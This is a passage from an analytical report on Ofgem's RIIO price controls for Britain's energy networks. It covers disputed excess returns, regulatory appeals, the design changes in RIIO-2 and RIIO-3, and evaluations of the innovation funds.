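CEPA doubted that Ofgem could ever make the risk of low returns as real as the chance of high ones. If that is right, RIIO could not have worked quite as its designers intended. CEPA also criticised Ofgem for including nothing in RIIO-1 to protect customers if returns were high for reasons other than the companies' performance.

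The imbalance predated RIIO, though. Companies also beat their baseline returns under the last RPI-X controls, most of them by more than under RIIO. UK Power Networks and the gas distributors did better under RIIO. RIIO did improve on RPI-X by updating the debt allowance every year, which removed a source of about half a percentage point of extra return.

### The £7.5bn estimate

In July 2017 Citizens Advice, the charity that represents energy consumers by law, had published a much larger estimate. It said customers would overpay the gas and electricity networks by £7.5bn during RIIO-1, and called on the companies to refund the money. The trade magazine Networks gave this as £285 per household over eight years.

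The method is set out in Citizens Advice's *Energy networks making £7.5bn in unjustified profit over 8 years*. The charity built its own model from Ofgem's financial models and published data, changed five of Ofgem's assumptions to ones it considered more realistic, and added up the difference:

- £3.0bn because Ofgem treated networks as 90% to 100% as risky as the average company, when market data suggested 60%
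- £3.4bn because Ofgem assumed higher interest rates and government bond yields than the ones that followed
- £1.1bn from the costs of staff and materials

Citizens Advice's *Energy Consumers’ Missing Billions* gives a low estimate of £3.5bn and a high estimate of £11.1bn for the total, depending on how much each assumption is changed.

The £3.0bn estimate reflects the same complaint about beta that the auditors later valued at £800m. The auditors looked only at electricity and used betas of 0.75 and 0.84 instead of 0.6. Using 0.6 in the rough calculation above gives about £2bn for electricity alone, and the gas networks could plausibly account for the rest. So the two figures are compatible, and the disagreement is about how safe a network company is.

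Shareholders received a £3.4bn windfall, but its size does not prove that Ofgem made a mistake at the time. Ofgem could not have known what interest rates would do, and customers would have benefited from the fixed assumption if rates had risen.

Citizens Advice gave two accounts of the £1.1bn. Its press release said Ofgem's incentives had rewarded companies for inflating their estimates of staff and material costs. Wild, writing for the charity in the trade magazine Utility Week, said those costs had turned out lower than forecast. The second account fits better with what CEPA found about input prices, since Ofgem did not take those forecasts from the companies.

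The charity also compared the networks' 19% profit margin with the 4% earned by large energy suppliers. This comparison is not very useful because a supplier mainly buys and resells energy, while a network company has to finance billions of pounds' worth of equipment, and its profit includes the return on that money.

In Utility Week's *Networks set to pocket £7.5bn in 'unjustified profits'*, the companies' trade body, the Energy Networks Association, replied that it made no sense to forecast excess profits up to 2023 while arguing that long-term forecasting was impossible. It also said that the Competition and Markets Authority had already rejected many of the claims when British Gas appealed. But British Gas won part of that appeal, which covered only electricity distribution and so could not settle the claims about gas and transmission.

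Ofgem's chief executive, Dermot Nolan, rejected the charity's modelling and figures. He said that the report raised important issues and that the next price control would be tougher for investors.

The Energy Networks Association was blunter about the charity's later research on utility regulation. In *Energy networks respond to Citizens Advice research on utility regulation*, the association's chief executive called the calculations "simply wrong" and said they left out the cost of preparing for renewable energy and electric cars. He also said network costs had fallen by 17% since 1990. Even if that is right, shareholders can still earn too much while costs are falling.

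Citizens Advice's criticism of fast-tracking was weaker. Utility Week reported that Citizens Advice saw little evidence that the policy had worked in electricity distribution, because the companies that settled later were earning much the same profits as the one Ofgem fast-tracked. Similar profits do not show whether competition to be fast-tracked led all the companies to submit lower-cost plans. CEPA estimated that fast-tracking probably did benefit customers in electricity distribution, where Ofgem could compare several companies, but could not tell whether fast-tracking the Scottish transmission companies had benefited customers.

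Both later reviews supported the charity's main point, that customers had paid for returns that performance did not justify, but neither confirmed the £7.5bn figure. Nearly half of that sum depends on interest rates that nobody predicted.

The dispute has continued into the later controls. Ofgem's *State of the Market Energy Infrastructure Highlights January 2026* (2026) reported that returns were lower in RIIO-2, which had a lower baseline and tighter incentives, although high inflation had increased some companies' gains on their debt. Citizens Advice's *Debt to society* valued such gains at about £4bn since 2021 and called them a windfall.

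In an application to take part in an appeal over RIIO-3, Citizens Advice (2026) cited the prices that buyers pay for network companies as further evidence. Engie is buying UK Power Networks for 1.5 times its regulatory asset value, and Iberdrola bought 88% of Electricity North West at 1.6 times. An investor who expected only the return it required would pay about 1.0 times. Growth alone cannot explain the difference, because new investment that earns only the required return adds nothing to a company's value. The buyers were risking their own money on the view that networks would keep earning more than they need, though buyers can be too optimistic.

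### The eight-year term

Because the controls lasted eight years instead of five, customers paid for Ofgem's mistakes for longer. CEPA considered it too early to judge the longer controls, with at most four years of data and some anecdotes from companies, but it noted that forecasts get worse the further ahead they reach. The longer term did not cause the gains from input prices, however, because those arose in the first four years and would also have occurred under a five-year control.

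Ofgem introduced the eight-year term to make companies think further ahead, but by 2020 it had told the National Audit Office that it had no evidence this had happened. A fair test would have been difficult because every network moved to eight years and some long-term projects pay off only after the control has ended. But Ofgem had good reason to look for a benefit, since the longer term was its own policy.

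Setting the price control for eight years rather than five cost customers about £300m, assuming the £800m from the high beta was spread evenly over the period and Ofgem would have corrected the beta after five years.

Some respondents had warned Ofgem about this in 2010. They suggested updating the allowed returns on both debt and equity every year in line with the markets. Ofgem did this for debt, but did not consider it for equity until it was too late. It later calculated that updating the equity return would have saved customers £200m, or £800m if it had also used a lower beta.

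In its defence, Ofgem said that annual updates could just as easily have made customers pay more. That argument is fair for interest rates but does not apply to the beta, which Ofgem fixed for eight years at a level that its own consultant's evidence did not support.

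## Appeals and later price controls: how mistakes were corrected

Ofgem corrected very little of RIIO-1 while it was running. An appeal cut the electricity distributors' revenue by about £105m, Ofgem refused to reopen their price control halfway through, and some companies voluntarily returned money. Most of the corrections came in the next round of price controls, from 2021. These protected customers from then on but did not refund what they had already paid.

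### The British Gas appeal

Two companies appealed against Ofgem's decision of 3 February 2015 on electricity distribution. Northern Powergrid challenged the terms of its own two licences. British Gas challenged all ten licences that Ofgem had not fast-tracked. As an energy supplier, British Gas pays distribution charges and has a commercial reason to want them lower.

British Gas gave the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) five grounds:

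- Distributors could recover some of their costs twice.
- The targets for power cuts and customer satisfaction were too easy.
- Ofgem's late change to the information quality incentive gave companies extra money for no good reason.
- Ofgem had made the wrong transitional arrangements when it changed how long customers would take to repay new investment.
- A new way of calculating the debt allowance was too generous.

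The CMA ordered a remedy only on the third.

The dispute about debt shows why the others were hard to win. Ofgem sets the debt allowance from an average of past market interest rates. British Gas wanted a ten-year average, but Ofgem had chosen one that would gradually lengthen towards twenty years, which the industry called the trombone. If interest rates have been falling by 0.2 percentage points a year, a ten-year average is 0.9 points above today's rate and a twenty-year average is 1.9 points above it, so the longer average costs customers more. But a company that borrowed steadily over twenty years is still paying the old rates. Either choice is defensible, and to win its appeal British Gas had to show that Ofgem's was wrong.

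That test is demanding because the CMA reviews the regulator's decision in an energy appeal rather than deciding the whole matter afresh, as its *Summary of provisional determinations* (2026) explains for a later case. It can overturn a decision only if the regulator neglected its statutory duties, gave them the wrong weight, got its facts wrong, made licence changes that don't achieve their stated effect, or broke the law. Setting a target that looks too easy is usually a matter of judgement and falls under none of these grounds. The change to the information quality incentive was more open to challenge, because Ofgem made it after the companies had submitted the forecasts that the incentive was supposed to improve.

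The CMA treated whether to adjust the incentive and by how much as separate questions. The £105m it took back was a little over a third of the £290m that the change had cost customers, and about 0.6% of the five company groups' combined cost benchmarks. The appeal could not affect Western Power Distribution, the fast-tracked company, because Ofgem had settled its licences earlier.

### Ofgem refuses to reopen the control

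RIIO-ED1 included a review halfway through, but Ofgem had limited it in advance to outputs and said it would not be a miniature price review. Ofgem could change an existing output if government policy had clearly changed, or add one that customers needed.

By December 2017 the distributors' high returns were publicly known, and Ofgem asked whether it should widen the mid-period review to cover finances and incentives. Fourteen of the 18 respondents strongly opposed this. Ofgem agreed with them in its *Decision on a Mid-Period Review for RIIO-ED1* (2018) and cancelled the review, because none of the issues raised fell within its original scope.

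Ofgem reasoned that investors lend to networks cheaply because they trust the regulator to keep to a settlement. If it took back profits halfway through, investors would expect it to do so again and would demand a higher return, which customers would pay. Ofgem estimated that resetting the incentive targets and reducing underspends could save customers up to £682m between 2019 and 2023, but that the damage to confidence could cost them between £300m and £3.1bn across all the RIIO-2 controls.

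The savings from reopening would come from one sector over four years, while a higher cost of capital would affect every gas and electricity network in the next round. Ofgem calculated that a 0.5 percentage point rise in the cost of equity would cancel the whole £682m. Its range of costs is equivalent to a rise of about 0.2 to 2.3 points, so reopening would have been worthwhile at the bottom of the range but a costly mistake at the top.

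So the decision depended on how strongly investors would react, and the National Audit Office later said that the evidence for this was thin. Ofgem cited academic studies and other regulators' decisions to show that a rise of 0.5 points in the cost of capital was "not unlikely". One respondent forecast a cost of over £800m a year, but had simply assumed that the cost of capital would rise by a full point. Another pointed to the companies' share prices since Ofgem published its consultation, but shares should fall when investors expect a company to lose excess profits, even if they think it no riskier than before. The best evidence came from Spain, where, according to one respondent, the threat of unexpected rule changes had made both shareholders and lenders see more risk.

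None of this shows that Ofgem was wrong. It had promised a narrow review, and a regulator's promises can't be relied on if it breaks them whenever that looks likely to save money. But this argument for keeping promises gets stronger as the regulator's mistakes get more expensive, which is uncomfortable for the customers who pay for them.

Ofgem said it could still recover money for customers through re-openers and through the reckoning at the end of the control, which had returned over £200m in the previous round. The distributors had also promised work on smarter networks, which they valued at over £600m, at no extra charge. But Ofgem acknowledged in the same decision that they already had incentives and obligations to do this sort of work.

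### Voluntary payments

Four of the nine electricity companies returned money voluntarily during RIIO-1. Ofgem had allowed one of them, Western Power Distribution, about £96m to move power lines out of the way of railways due to be electrified. In July 2017 the government cancelled several of the schemes. The other distributors had a re-opener for rail work, but Western Power Distribution did not, because Ofgem had accepted its plan early. It was therefore entitled to treat the unspent money as an underspend.

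Ofgem consulted on widening the review just enough to deal with this. Western Power Distribution then offered to return £77m, on condition that Ofgem gave it the same protection as the others if the government changed its mind again. Ofgem agreed, so it no longer had reason to widen the review.

Ofgem got most of the money back without breaking its word, and the company exchanged a windfall it might have lost for cover against a future cost. But this way of correcting mistakes depends on how embarrassed a company feels. The railway money was easy to identify and hard to justify keeping. Profits from an easy target for reducing power cuts are harder to identify and easier to justify keeping, and five of the nine companies paid nothing. One respondent argued that Ofgem should turn voluntary returns into a formal rule.

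### What RIIO-2 changed

For RIIO-2, Ofgem wrote more of the rules for corrections into the settlement in advance. Investors know those rules before they commit money, so Ofgem breaks no promise when it applies them later.

| Fault in RIIO-1 | Remedy in RIIO-2 | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Customers paid for errors for eight years | Five-year controls | More frequent reviews, and less time for companies to profit from new ideas |
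| Forecasts of input prices and market returns went wrong | Annual updates using published indices | Customers pay more if prices or interest rates rise |
| Companies kept part of the money for work they did not do | Allowances tied to named projects or volumes of work | Ofgem has to specify the work |
| Generous allowances turned into large profits | Lower sharing factors | Companies gain less from real savings |
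| Returns could be very high for any reason | Automatic adjustment of extreme returns | Also takes money from companies that earned it |
| Companies usually beat their targets | A deduction from the allowed return | The CMA struck it down |

Ofgem calls the third remedy a price control deliverable. Suppose Ofgem allows a company £50m to rebuild ten substations and the company rebuilds eight. Under a single totex allowance with a 50% sharing factor, the company would keep £5m of the £10m it had not spent. With a deliverable, Ofgem takes back the full £10m, and the company keeps a share only of what it saves on the eight it rebuilt. Ofgem recovers the money automatically for routine work with well-known costs, but for large projects it assesses what the company delivered before deciding.

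This deals with the problem Ofgem had with National Grid's underspend, when it could not tell whether the company had done the same work for less money or had done less work. It also takes away some of the freedom RIIO was supposed to give companies. A company that finds it can manage with eight substations benefits customers but may get no reward for doing so.

Lower sharing factors have a similar drawback, because they reduce what a company keeps from real savings as well as from allowances that Ofgem set too high. Electricity distributors kept more than half of any underspend in RIIO-1, but the gas transmission company's share in RIIO-2 was 39%. On a £100m underspend, that share is £39m instead of perhaps £55m.

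The adjustment of extreme returns limits both gains and losses. If the rule halved any gain or loss beyond three percentage points from the baseline, a company heading for five points above the baseline would keep four, and one heading for five points below would lose four. Ofgem can apply the adjustment without knowing why a return is high, so it helps against mistakes that nobody can identify. CEPA had criticised RIIO-1 for having no protection of this kind.

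### The 2021 appeals

The last remedy in the table was the outperformance wedge. Ofgem expected companies to keep beating their targets because they would always know more about their costs than it did. It therefore set the allowed return on equity below its estimate of what investors required, expecting the gains to make up the difference. If investors needed 4.5% and Ofgem expected the average company to gain 0.25 percentage points from its incentives, it would allow 4.25%.

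The transmission and gas distribution companies appealed. On 28 October 2021, seven months into the new control, the CMA ruled for all the appellants on the wedge. But it upheld the lower cost of equity, according to Utility Week's *CMA issues final determination on RIIO2 appeals*. The companies complained that the CMA had deferred too much to Ofgem, and the CMA replied that it had examined the evidence carefully.

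Ofgem had good evidence that companies tended to beat their baseline returns, since they had done so for decades. But it applied the wedge deduction to every company, so one that only just met its targets would earn less than Ofgem itself thought investors needed. Ofgem was also in effect admitting that it expected its own targets to be too easy. Setting harder targets would have been more direct, but Ofgem had struggled to do that.

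Blackstone Chambers, whose barristers acted on both sides, reports that the companies also won parts of their arguments on expected efficiency gains and on the process for changing licences. Ofgem conceded two errors early on, about the cost of diverting gas pipes and its reward for good business plans. The CMA dismissed everything else, so the other five remedies stayed in place.

Wales & West Utilities, a gas distributor, then took the CMA to court. The High Court found that the CMA had made errors, but the company lost because they had not sufficiently affected the outcome. The CMA had held that Ofgem need only consider what the companies needed collectively, but the court ruled that the law requires Ofgem to consider each company's needs. In *System re-boot*, the law firm Freshfields expects this ruling to have far-reaching effects on later appeals.

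Northern Powergrid appealed again over RIIO-2 for electricity distribution, on what Ofgem called two narrow technical points. The CMA found for Ofgem on one and told it to reconsider the other. Apart from British Gas, every appellant in these cases was a network company defending its own revenue. Appeals are therefore much better at correcting settlements that are too harsh than ones that are too generous. A company losing millions has more reason to appeal, and more money for lawyers, than a household losing a few pounds a year.

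### RIIO-3: deciding most of the money later

RIIO-3 takes built-in correction much further. Ofgem approved less than a third of the possible spending at the start. The electricity transmission companies alone may need to spend more than £70bn, of which at least £44bn is committed, counting projects already in progress. Ofgem will release the rest as it becomes clear which lines the country needs and what they will cost.

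This avoids the mistake Ofgem made in Scotland in RIIO-1, when it gave companies fixed sums for wind farm connections that developers later cancelled. In its overview, Ofgem chooses an index when prices are uncertain, a formula based on the amount of work when quantities are uncertain, and a re-opener when both are. For small sums, it gives companies a pot they can use without asking, but they must return what they don't spend.

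The electricity transmission companies also have a stepped sharing factor: their share of an over- or underspend changes once the total passes a certain size. Ofgem says this balances cost efficiency against the risk of delivering so much construction. For example, a company might bear 40% of the first £100m it overspends and 10% of anything beyond that. If a £1bn programme costs £1.3bn, the company loses £60m instead of the £120m it would lose at a flat 40%. This makes a huge programme with a fixed allowance less risky to take on. But once the company is £100m over, it has less reason to limit further spending, because each pound it avoids spending saves it only 10p and saves customers the other 90p. Gas transmission keeps its flat 39%.

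In December 2025 Ofgem announced allowances of £28.1bn, with £17.8bn for gas and £10.3bn for electricity. *Ofgem allows only initial funding in RIIO-3* (Mitchell, 2025) reported the same total and put it 16% above the draft. The overview now gives £28.7bn and 18%. Both percentages imply a draft total of a little over £24bn, so the final allowances went up. Electricity transmission rose by about £0.4bn and gas distribution by about £0.2bn. Gas transmission did not change, since National Gas had reported the same £3.2bn when the decision came out.

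Ofgem gives no reason for the increase on its decision page, *RIIO-3 Final Determinations for the Electricity Transmission, Gas Distribution and Gas Transmission*. Either late corrections to the allowances or a change in what Ofgem counts as initial funding would fit the figures. Ofgem's estimate of the effect on household network charges is £108 a year by 2031 in both versions.

### Returns and the inflation windfall

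For RIIO-3, Ofgem allows a return on equity of 6.12% for gas and 5.70% for electricity transmission. National Grid also quotes 6.12% for its transmission business, assuming that debt finances 60% of the asset value. That is compatible with the 5.70% figure if Ofgem assumed less debt, because shareholders bear less risk when a company borrows less. The overall cost of capital, across debt and equity, is 5.18% for gas and averages 5.64% for electricity transmission. Ofgem says these returns reflect the rise in interest rates since it set RIIO-2.

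The equity figures are numerically close to the 6% to 7% of RIIO-1, but a return of 6% above inflation is worth less than it was then. Ofgem now measures inflation with a version of the consumer prices index, which normally rises more slowly than the retail prices index it used before.

The biggest change is to how Ofgem treats debt. Under the old method, if a company had £600m of debt at a fixed 5% and expected inflation was 2%, Ofgem allowed it roughly 3% in cash, or £18m a year. Ofgem also raised the £600m of asset value behind the debt in line with inflation, which added £12m. Together these covered the £30m of interest. If inflation reached 10%, the asset value rose by £60m instead, but the company still owed only £30m in interest, so its shareholders were £48m better off.

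In RIIO-3 Ofgem pays the full 5% on fixed-rate debt directly, with no inflation added on top. This removes both the windfall and the loss that shareholders would have made from unexpectedly low inflation.

Ofgem could see this problem well before RIIO-2 ended, and Citizens Advice put the gains at about £4bn. Ofgem still left the RIIO-2 rules unchanged, arguing that reopening the control might cost customers more than it recovered, a risk it noted Citizens Advice had also recognised. It had made the same argument in 2018 about a sum several times smaller. RIIO-2 had far more built-in corrections than RIIO-1, but none dealt with inflation at levels Britain had not seen for 30 years.

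### The 2026 appeals

No transmission company appealed against RIIO-3, according to the Gas and Electricity Markets Authority (GEMA), Ofgem's governing body, in its response to the appeals. This suggests that the companies found the settlement at least acceptable, though it doesn't show whether it was too generous to them.

Five gas distribution licence holders, belonging to four companies, appealed in March 2026. All of them objected to Ofgem's assumption that even the most efficient company can become 1% more productive every year. Ofgem deducts these expected savings from their allowances in advance, and the deduction grows each year. A company with modelled costs of £100m a year would be allowed about £15m less over five years if the deduction started in the first year.

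The distributors argued that Britain's productivity has grown slowly and that this affects them too. Citizens Advice, which the CMA allowed to take part on this point, replied that estimates from competitive industries are probably too low for regulated monopolies. That is plausible if monopolies have more waste left to remove. However, Ofgem separately requires lagging companies to catch up with the best, so the allowances should already exclude some of this waste before the 1% applies.

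SGN, which runs gas networks in Scotland and southern England, also objected to how Ofgem had estimated the company's costs. Ofgem had replaced SGN's forecasts for some iron mains work with an industry-wide figure and combined several causes of cost into one measure, using the same weights for every company.

In August the CMA provisionally found that Ofgem was not wrong on any of these points. It issued its final determinations on 29 October, seven months into the control, and published them with an order a week later. The CMA's case page, *Energy licence modification appeals 2026* (2026), gives the dates but not the result.

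### The price of flexibility

Ofgem accepts that adjusting allowances during a control can complicate the rules and delay investment while it decides. It has not quantified either effect for RIIO-3.

Even small parts of the settlement are complex. To encourage electricity transmission companies and gas distributors to buy electric vans, Ofgem created a deliverable with a standard cost for each type of vehicle. It had meant to include chargers, but dropped them because charging costs varied too much between companies, and then had to provide for them elsewhere in the settlement. The scheme does not apply to National Gas or the transmission company in the north of Scotland. Specifying the work on a high-voltage network will take far more tailoring than specifying vans.

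Five-year controls also mean that Ofgem is nearly always preparing the next one. It opened the RIIO-3 process in September 2022, only 18 months into RIIO-2 and three and a half years before RIIO-3 began. A mistake that emerges in the third year of a control can therefore come too late to inform early decisions about the next one.

Delay is the more expensive problem in electricity transmission. While a company waits for approval, customers can end up paying for longer for generators whose power the grid cannot carry. Ofgem has responded by giving companies more money for early design work, bringing in independent engineers to speed up its cost assessments, and automatically approving the need for key projects in the national network plan drawn up by NESO, the system operator.

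Automatic approval probably makes sense while the grid is so far behind, because delays cost customers money now and a line built too early may still be useful later. But it moves the main check on whether a project is needed from Ofgem to NESO's plan. If that plan overestimates demand, Ofgem can still challenge what a line costs, but customers will pay for the line for decades.

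## Evaluations of the innovation funds: benefits, adoption and reporting

The innovation funds have probably been worth more than they cost, but the case for them depends mostly on forecasts by the companies that received the money. Evaluators have found useful trials and some lasting changes in how the companies work. They know much less about what customers have gained so far, or which projects the companies would have run without the funds.

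### Forecast benefits of the Low Carbon Networks Fund

In 2016 the consultancies Pöyry and Ricardo evaluated all 65 projects in the Low Carbon Networks Fund, which had cost about £275m. They asked each distributor how much its projects had saved by March 2016 and would save by March 2031. They then checked the answers against the projects' bids and final reports, compared similar projects, and questioned the companies about anything odd. They found some savings that companies had counted twice. But no independent data existed, so they could check the figures for consistency, not accuracy.

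The savings up to March 2016 came to £96m, about a third of the cost. The companies expected another £1.7bn to £2.3bn over the following 15 years, so roughly 95% of the estimated benefit was still a forecast. Some delay was inevitable, because only 11 of the 23 large projects had finished by May 2016, and several were preparation for electric cars and heat pumps that customers were not yet buying in large numbers.

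In National Grid's *Good investments*, Western Power Distribution's innovation team reported that four projects costing £29.4m had delivered savings or returns of £129.53m. That is more than Pöyry found for the entire fund up to March 2016. The company may have counted later savings or forecasts, but giving the total to the nearest £10,000 still implies far more certainty than anyone had.

The published estimates for the fund as a whole range from £0.7bn to £11bn, because they measure different things:

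| What the estimate covers | Range |
|---|---|
| Savings on the networks of the companies that ran the trials, before deductions | £1.8bn to £2.4bn |
| The same, minus costs and savings that would have happened anyway | £1.1bn to £1.7bn |
| The same, also discounted at 3.5% a year | £0.8bn to £1.2bn |
| Savings if all distributors adopted the suitable innovations, before deductions | £7bn to £11bn |
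| Ofgem's figure for adoption across Britain, after deductions and discounting | £4.8bn to £8.1bn |
| Ofgem's cautious estimate of the net gain to consumers | About £0.7bn |

Pöyry's headline finding was that the future net benefit would be 4.5 to 6.5 times the cost of the fund. This fits the second row of the table but not Ofgem's £4.8bn to £8.1bn, which is about 17 to 29 times the cost. Pöyry took the £1.8bn to £2.4bn, deducted 20% for savings that would have happened anyway, and subtracted the costs, leaving £1.1bn to £1.7bn. Dividing that by the £250m that Ofgem had approved gives 4.4 to 6.8, which is close enough to the headline range after allowing for rounding.

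The headline multiple therefore assumes that, with few exceptions, only the company that ran a trial will use the result. It also counts a pound saved in 2031 the same as one saved in 2016. Governments normally discount later savings, and at the Treasury's rate of 3.5%, £1 in ten years' time is worth 71p today. Pöyry did not discount its main estimate because most companies could not say when their savings would arrive. When it tested the effect by spreading the savings evenly over the period and discounting them, the net benefit fell to between £0.8bn and £1.2bn, or about three to four times the cost.

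For the larger range, Pöyry judged which innovations would work on other networks and scaled up their savings in proportion to customer numbers. For example, if an innovation saved £10m for a distributor with 5 million customers, adopting it for all 29 million would save £58m. The method is crude because a crowded London network and a rural Scottish one have different problems. Pöyry also made no separate allowance for the other companies' cost of installing the innovations.

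Ofgem published the £4.8bn to £8.1bn range in *The network innovation review* (2016), where it explained that the figures were discounted and left out the 20% that would have happened anyway. The range is hard to reproduce. Treating Pöyry's £7bn to £11bn in the same way as the smaller estimate gives only about £4.0bn to £6.5bn. The result is much closer, at about £5.1bn to £8bn, if Pöyry's range leaves out the savings on the original companies' own networks and Ofgem added them back. Skipping the 20% deduction would give a similar result. Networks' *LCNF benefits could reach £7.8bn* reported another range, £4.5bn to £7.8bn, from a speech by Ofgem's chief executive. Both ends are £0.3bn lower than in Ofgem's review. The fund cost the same amount, so one version may subtract the cost and the other may not.

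### What customers might gain

All these estimates count benefits to anyone, including generators and the network companies. Ofgem therefore made a more cautious estimate for consumers alone. It assumed that:

- half of the benefits would have happened anyway
- distributors would pass on 40% of their savings during RIIO-ED1
- Ofgem would spot half of the savings when it set RIIO-ED2
- generators and others would pass on half of what they gained
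- half of the innovations that suited other networks would spread to them

On these assumptions, consumers would gain about £1bn at a cost of roughly £300m, a net benefit of around £700m. If no innovation spread to other companies, consumers would roughly break even. So nearly all of the expected net benefit depended on companies copying each other, which nobody had yet seen them do on a large scale.

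Ofgem's test is sensible and more informative than the £8.1bn figure. Ofgem made cautious assumptions about who would receive the savings, but it used the companies' forecasts of those savings unchanged.

The carbon estimates have similar problems. Pöyry estimated that the projects had avoided about 3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide by March 2016 and could avoid 107 million to 215 million tonnes in future. In its press release, Ofgem said the projects were expected to save up to 215 million tonnes, without mentioning that this was the top of the range and required companies across Britain to adopt the innovations. For comparison, Britain's entire energy supply industry emitted about 136 million tonnes in 2015. Most of the savings also depend on what others do. A network company can make it easier to connect a solar farm, for example, but the saving depends on whether someone builds the farm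 and what power it replaces.

### The Strategic Innovation Fund's £31bn

Innovate UK's *Impact Report* (2026) gives a much larger forecast, estimating that Strategic Innovation Fund projects could deliver £31.3bn of benefits by 2050. That is about 117 times the £267.9m the fund had awarded to 299 projects by January 2026. Innovate UK runs the fund, so the evaluation is not independent, although the report is unusually frank about its own weaknesses.

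The estimate starts with the cost-benefit analyses that companies submit with their applications. Innovate UK found that many of these were too optimistic, mostly because they left out the cost of installing and running the innovation over its lifetime. Companies also used different methods, and sometimes claimed the same benefits for separate projects working on the same problem.

Innovate UK therefore reduced the companies' figures in two steps. It first scored the quality of each analysis and discounted the figures from the weaker ones. Then it multiplied the result by a "maturity" percentage, taken from the scores that monitoring officers give projects for scope, timekeeping, risk management, project management and plans for using the results.

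Suppose a company forecasts £100m of benefits, Innovate UK counts 80% of that after checking the analysis, and the project's monitoring officer gives it 20 out of 25 points. The adjusted benefit is £100m × 80% × 20/25 = £64m. But the score measures how well the project is going, not the chance that a company will put the innovation into use. Only 41% of completed Alpha projects go on to a Beta demonstration. Applying that rate here would cut the £64m to £26m, and even a successful demonstration wouldn't guarantee that the company installed anything. Innovate UK acknowledges that the £31.3bn depends on projects being deployed and achieving all their forecast benefits.

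The total also depends on very few projects. Seven account for 71% of it, and one of them, the hydrogen project NextGen Electrolysis, accounts for 34%, or more than £10bn. Ofgem has stopped companies from spending their RIIO-3 innovation allowances on hydrogen heating and blending, so it is odd that a hydrogen project makes up a third of the fund's forecast value. Innovate UK plans to analyse the seven projects more closely, which would be worth doing before anyone quotes the total again.

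The larger multiple also does not show that the new fund is better than the old one, because the two evaluations counted benefits differently. Nearly half of the £31.3bn is environmental benefit, equivalent to 78.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide at about £190 a tonne. Pöyry valued carbon at £5.91 a tonne and kept it out of its financial totals. At Pöyry's price, the same carbon would be worth less than £0.5bn instead of about £15bn. The financial benefits alone come to about £7bn, or 26 times the money awarded. Innovate UK also counts benefits up to 2050, while Pöyry stopped at 2031.

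These models are useful for seeing what would have to happen for the funds to pay off and which projects deserve a closer look. They are poor evidence of what customers have received, and the annual benefits of the Strategic Innovation Fund are not due to peak until 2038.

### Have companies adopted the results?

Pöyry and Ricardo divided the Low Carbon Networks Fund's projects into about 120 innovations and judged how close each was to everyday use. They used the companies' answers, their own project assessments and a review by University of Strathclyde researchers, who had scored the evidence for deploying each innovation from −4 (strongly against) to +4 (strongly in favour).

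| Readiness | Share of innovations |
|---|---|
| Potential for normal business now | 37% |
| Likely to be useful if circumstances change, such as more people buying electric cars | 41% |
| Needs significant further work | 22% |

Pöyry describes the innovations counted in the 37% as suitable for use in one place and as successfully rolled out in another. Ofgem's press release said that 37% of projects "could become" normal business. "Suitable for use" is the safer reading, because the researchers judged readiness and did not count installations. Pöyry's assessment also drew on *Summary of the Low Carbon Networks Fund learning* (Meskhi, Castro and Sprawson, 2016), a separate review of adoption that Ofgem had commissioned.

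Some companies had changed how they worked. Electricity North West added 29,000 new solar connections in the year to March 2016 without reinforcing any main lines, using an approach it had developed in a small project. UK Power Networks used live temperature readings to get more capacity from a transformer at one site, which let it put off £1.25m of reinforcement. Scottish and Southern Energy's early work on monitoring local networks showed how expensive the equipment was, and there were signs that the cost could fall from £5,000 to £1,000 per installation.

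Other ideas did less well. Trials that asked households to shift their electricity use had little effect on demand. Live ratings worked on some overhead lines, but cables and other transformers needed more research, and the monitoring could cost more than it saved. If other companies hear about these findings, they can avoid paying to repeat the same trials.

About 70% of the forecast benefits from the projects closest to everyday use would go to generators and others outside the distribution companies. A company has little financial reason to adopt an innovation that mainly benefits others, but developers waiting to connect wind farms will press it for cheaper connections, and government targets for renewable energy added to the pressure. An innovation without such customers needs support from inside the company.

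Citizens Advice's *From Innovation to Impact*, a review of projects funded under RIIO-1, found that the projects had produced valuable lessons, but that there was only weak evidence of innovations spreading and limited progress in making them part of normal business. Most of the work had focused on technical improvements to equipment, with less attention to consumers. The National Audit Office had already found that only five of 22 large projects dealt with heating or transport, arguably the areas where the networks face the biggest changes.

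Innovate UK thinks the main obstacle to adoption is that nobody in the operating business is responsible for using the innovation when the trial ends. The innovation team moves on, people who understand the project leave, and senior managers see no reason to pay for installation. Innovate UK recommends putting a senior person from the operating side in charge by the Beta stage at the latest, and reports that projects that had one from the start have consistently done better. That may be good advice, but companies are also more likely to appoint someone to a project they already intend to use.

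Innovate UK also blames the price control. Ofgem funded research separately because the benefits may arrive after the next review or go to someone else, and a company faces the same problem when it decides whether to use the results. The £50m set aside for deployment in RIIO-3 should help, but it could pay for only a small part of the installation needed to produce benefits on the scale of the forecasts.

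### Changes in company culture

Ofgem also wanted the Low Carbon Networks Fund to make innovation part of the distributors' normal work. Pöyry concluded that the fund had moved them from a "low" level of innovation to a "moderate" one. A company at the low level has little interest in new ideas and leaves them to its suppliers. A highly innovative company treats innovation as vital to its success, and Pöyry thought many distributors still did not.

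The best evidence that the distributors changed is the number of people they had working on innovation. Between 2010 and 2015, their specialist teams grew from 27 to 90 technical staff, from none to 14 commercial staff, and from six to 29 support staff. Several companies also moved people from these teams into the main business, or set up new groups to put project results into practice. These were real changes in how the companies organised the work, but they needed many of the new staff to run the funded projects, and staff numbers dipped slightly when some of the larger projects finished.

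Pöyry also sent 157 questionnaires to project partners and others in the industry, and about 28% came back. Just over half of respondents thought the fund had made innovation part of the distributors' core business, while 32% thought this was still in progress and 11% thought the fund had failed to do so. Many respondents had worked on the projects, so they knew them well but also had reason to praise them.

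The survey is more useful for showing how the fund worked in practice, including problems that a check of project spending would be unlikely to reveal. Some respondents worried that competing for money discouraged companies from sharing what they knew or discussing failures. Others said that fixed targets and timetables made projects conservative, because partners were under pressure to show success. Small firms struggled with the cost of bidding, delayed payments and the rules on intellectual property.

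The Strategic Innovation Fund seems to have some of the same difficulties. Innovate UK observed that projects were more likely to reach large demonstrations if they were close to a network company's usual business. About 27% of projects on flexible demand and on network resilience reached that stage, compared with 13% of those on low-carbon heating and transport. Innovate UK concluded that companies generally propose projects that will save them money, even though Ofgem set up the fund for more ambitious work.

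Companies also appear to time their applications to suit the price control. Awards fell from £106m in the second round to £39m in the third and £13m in the fourth. Innovate UK suspects that companies were busy writing their next business plans and may have held ideas back in the hope of better terms in RIIO-3. It can't yet be sure of this because the last two rounds were still open when it collected the figures.

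### What project reports leave out

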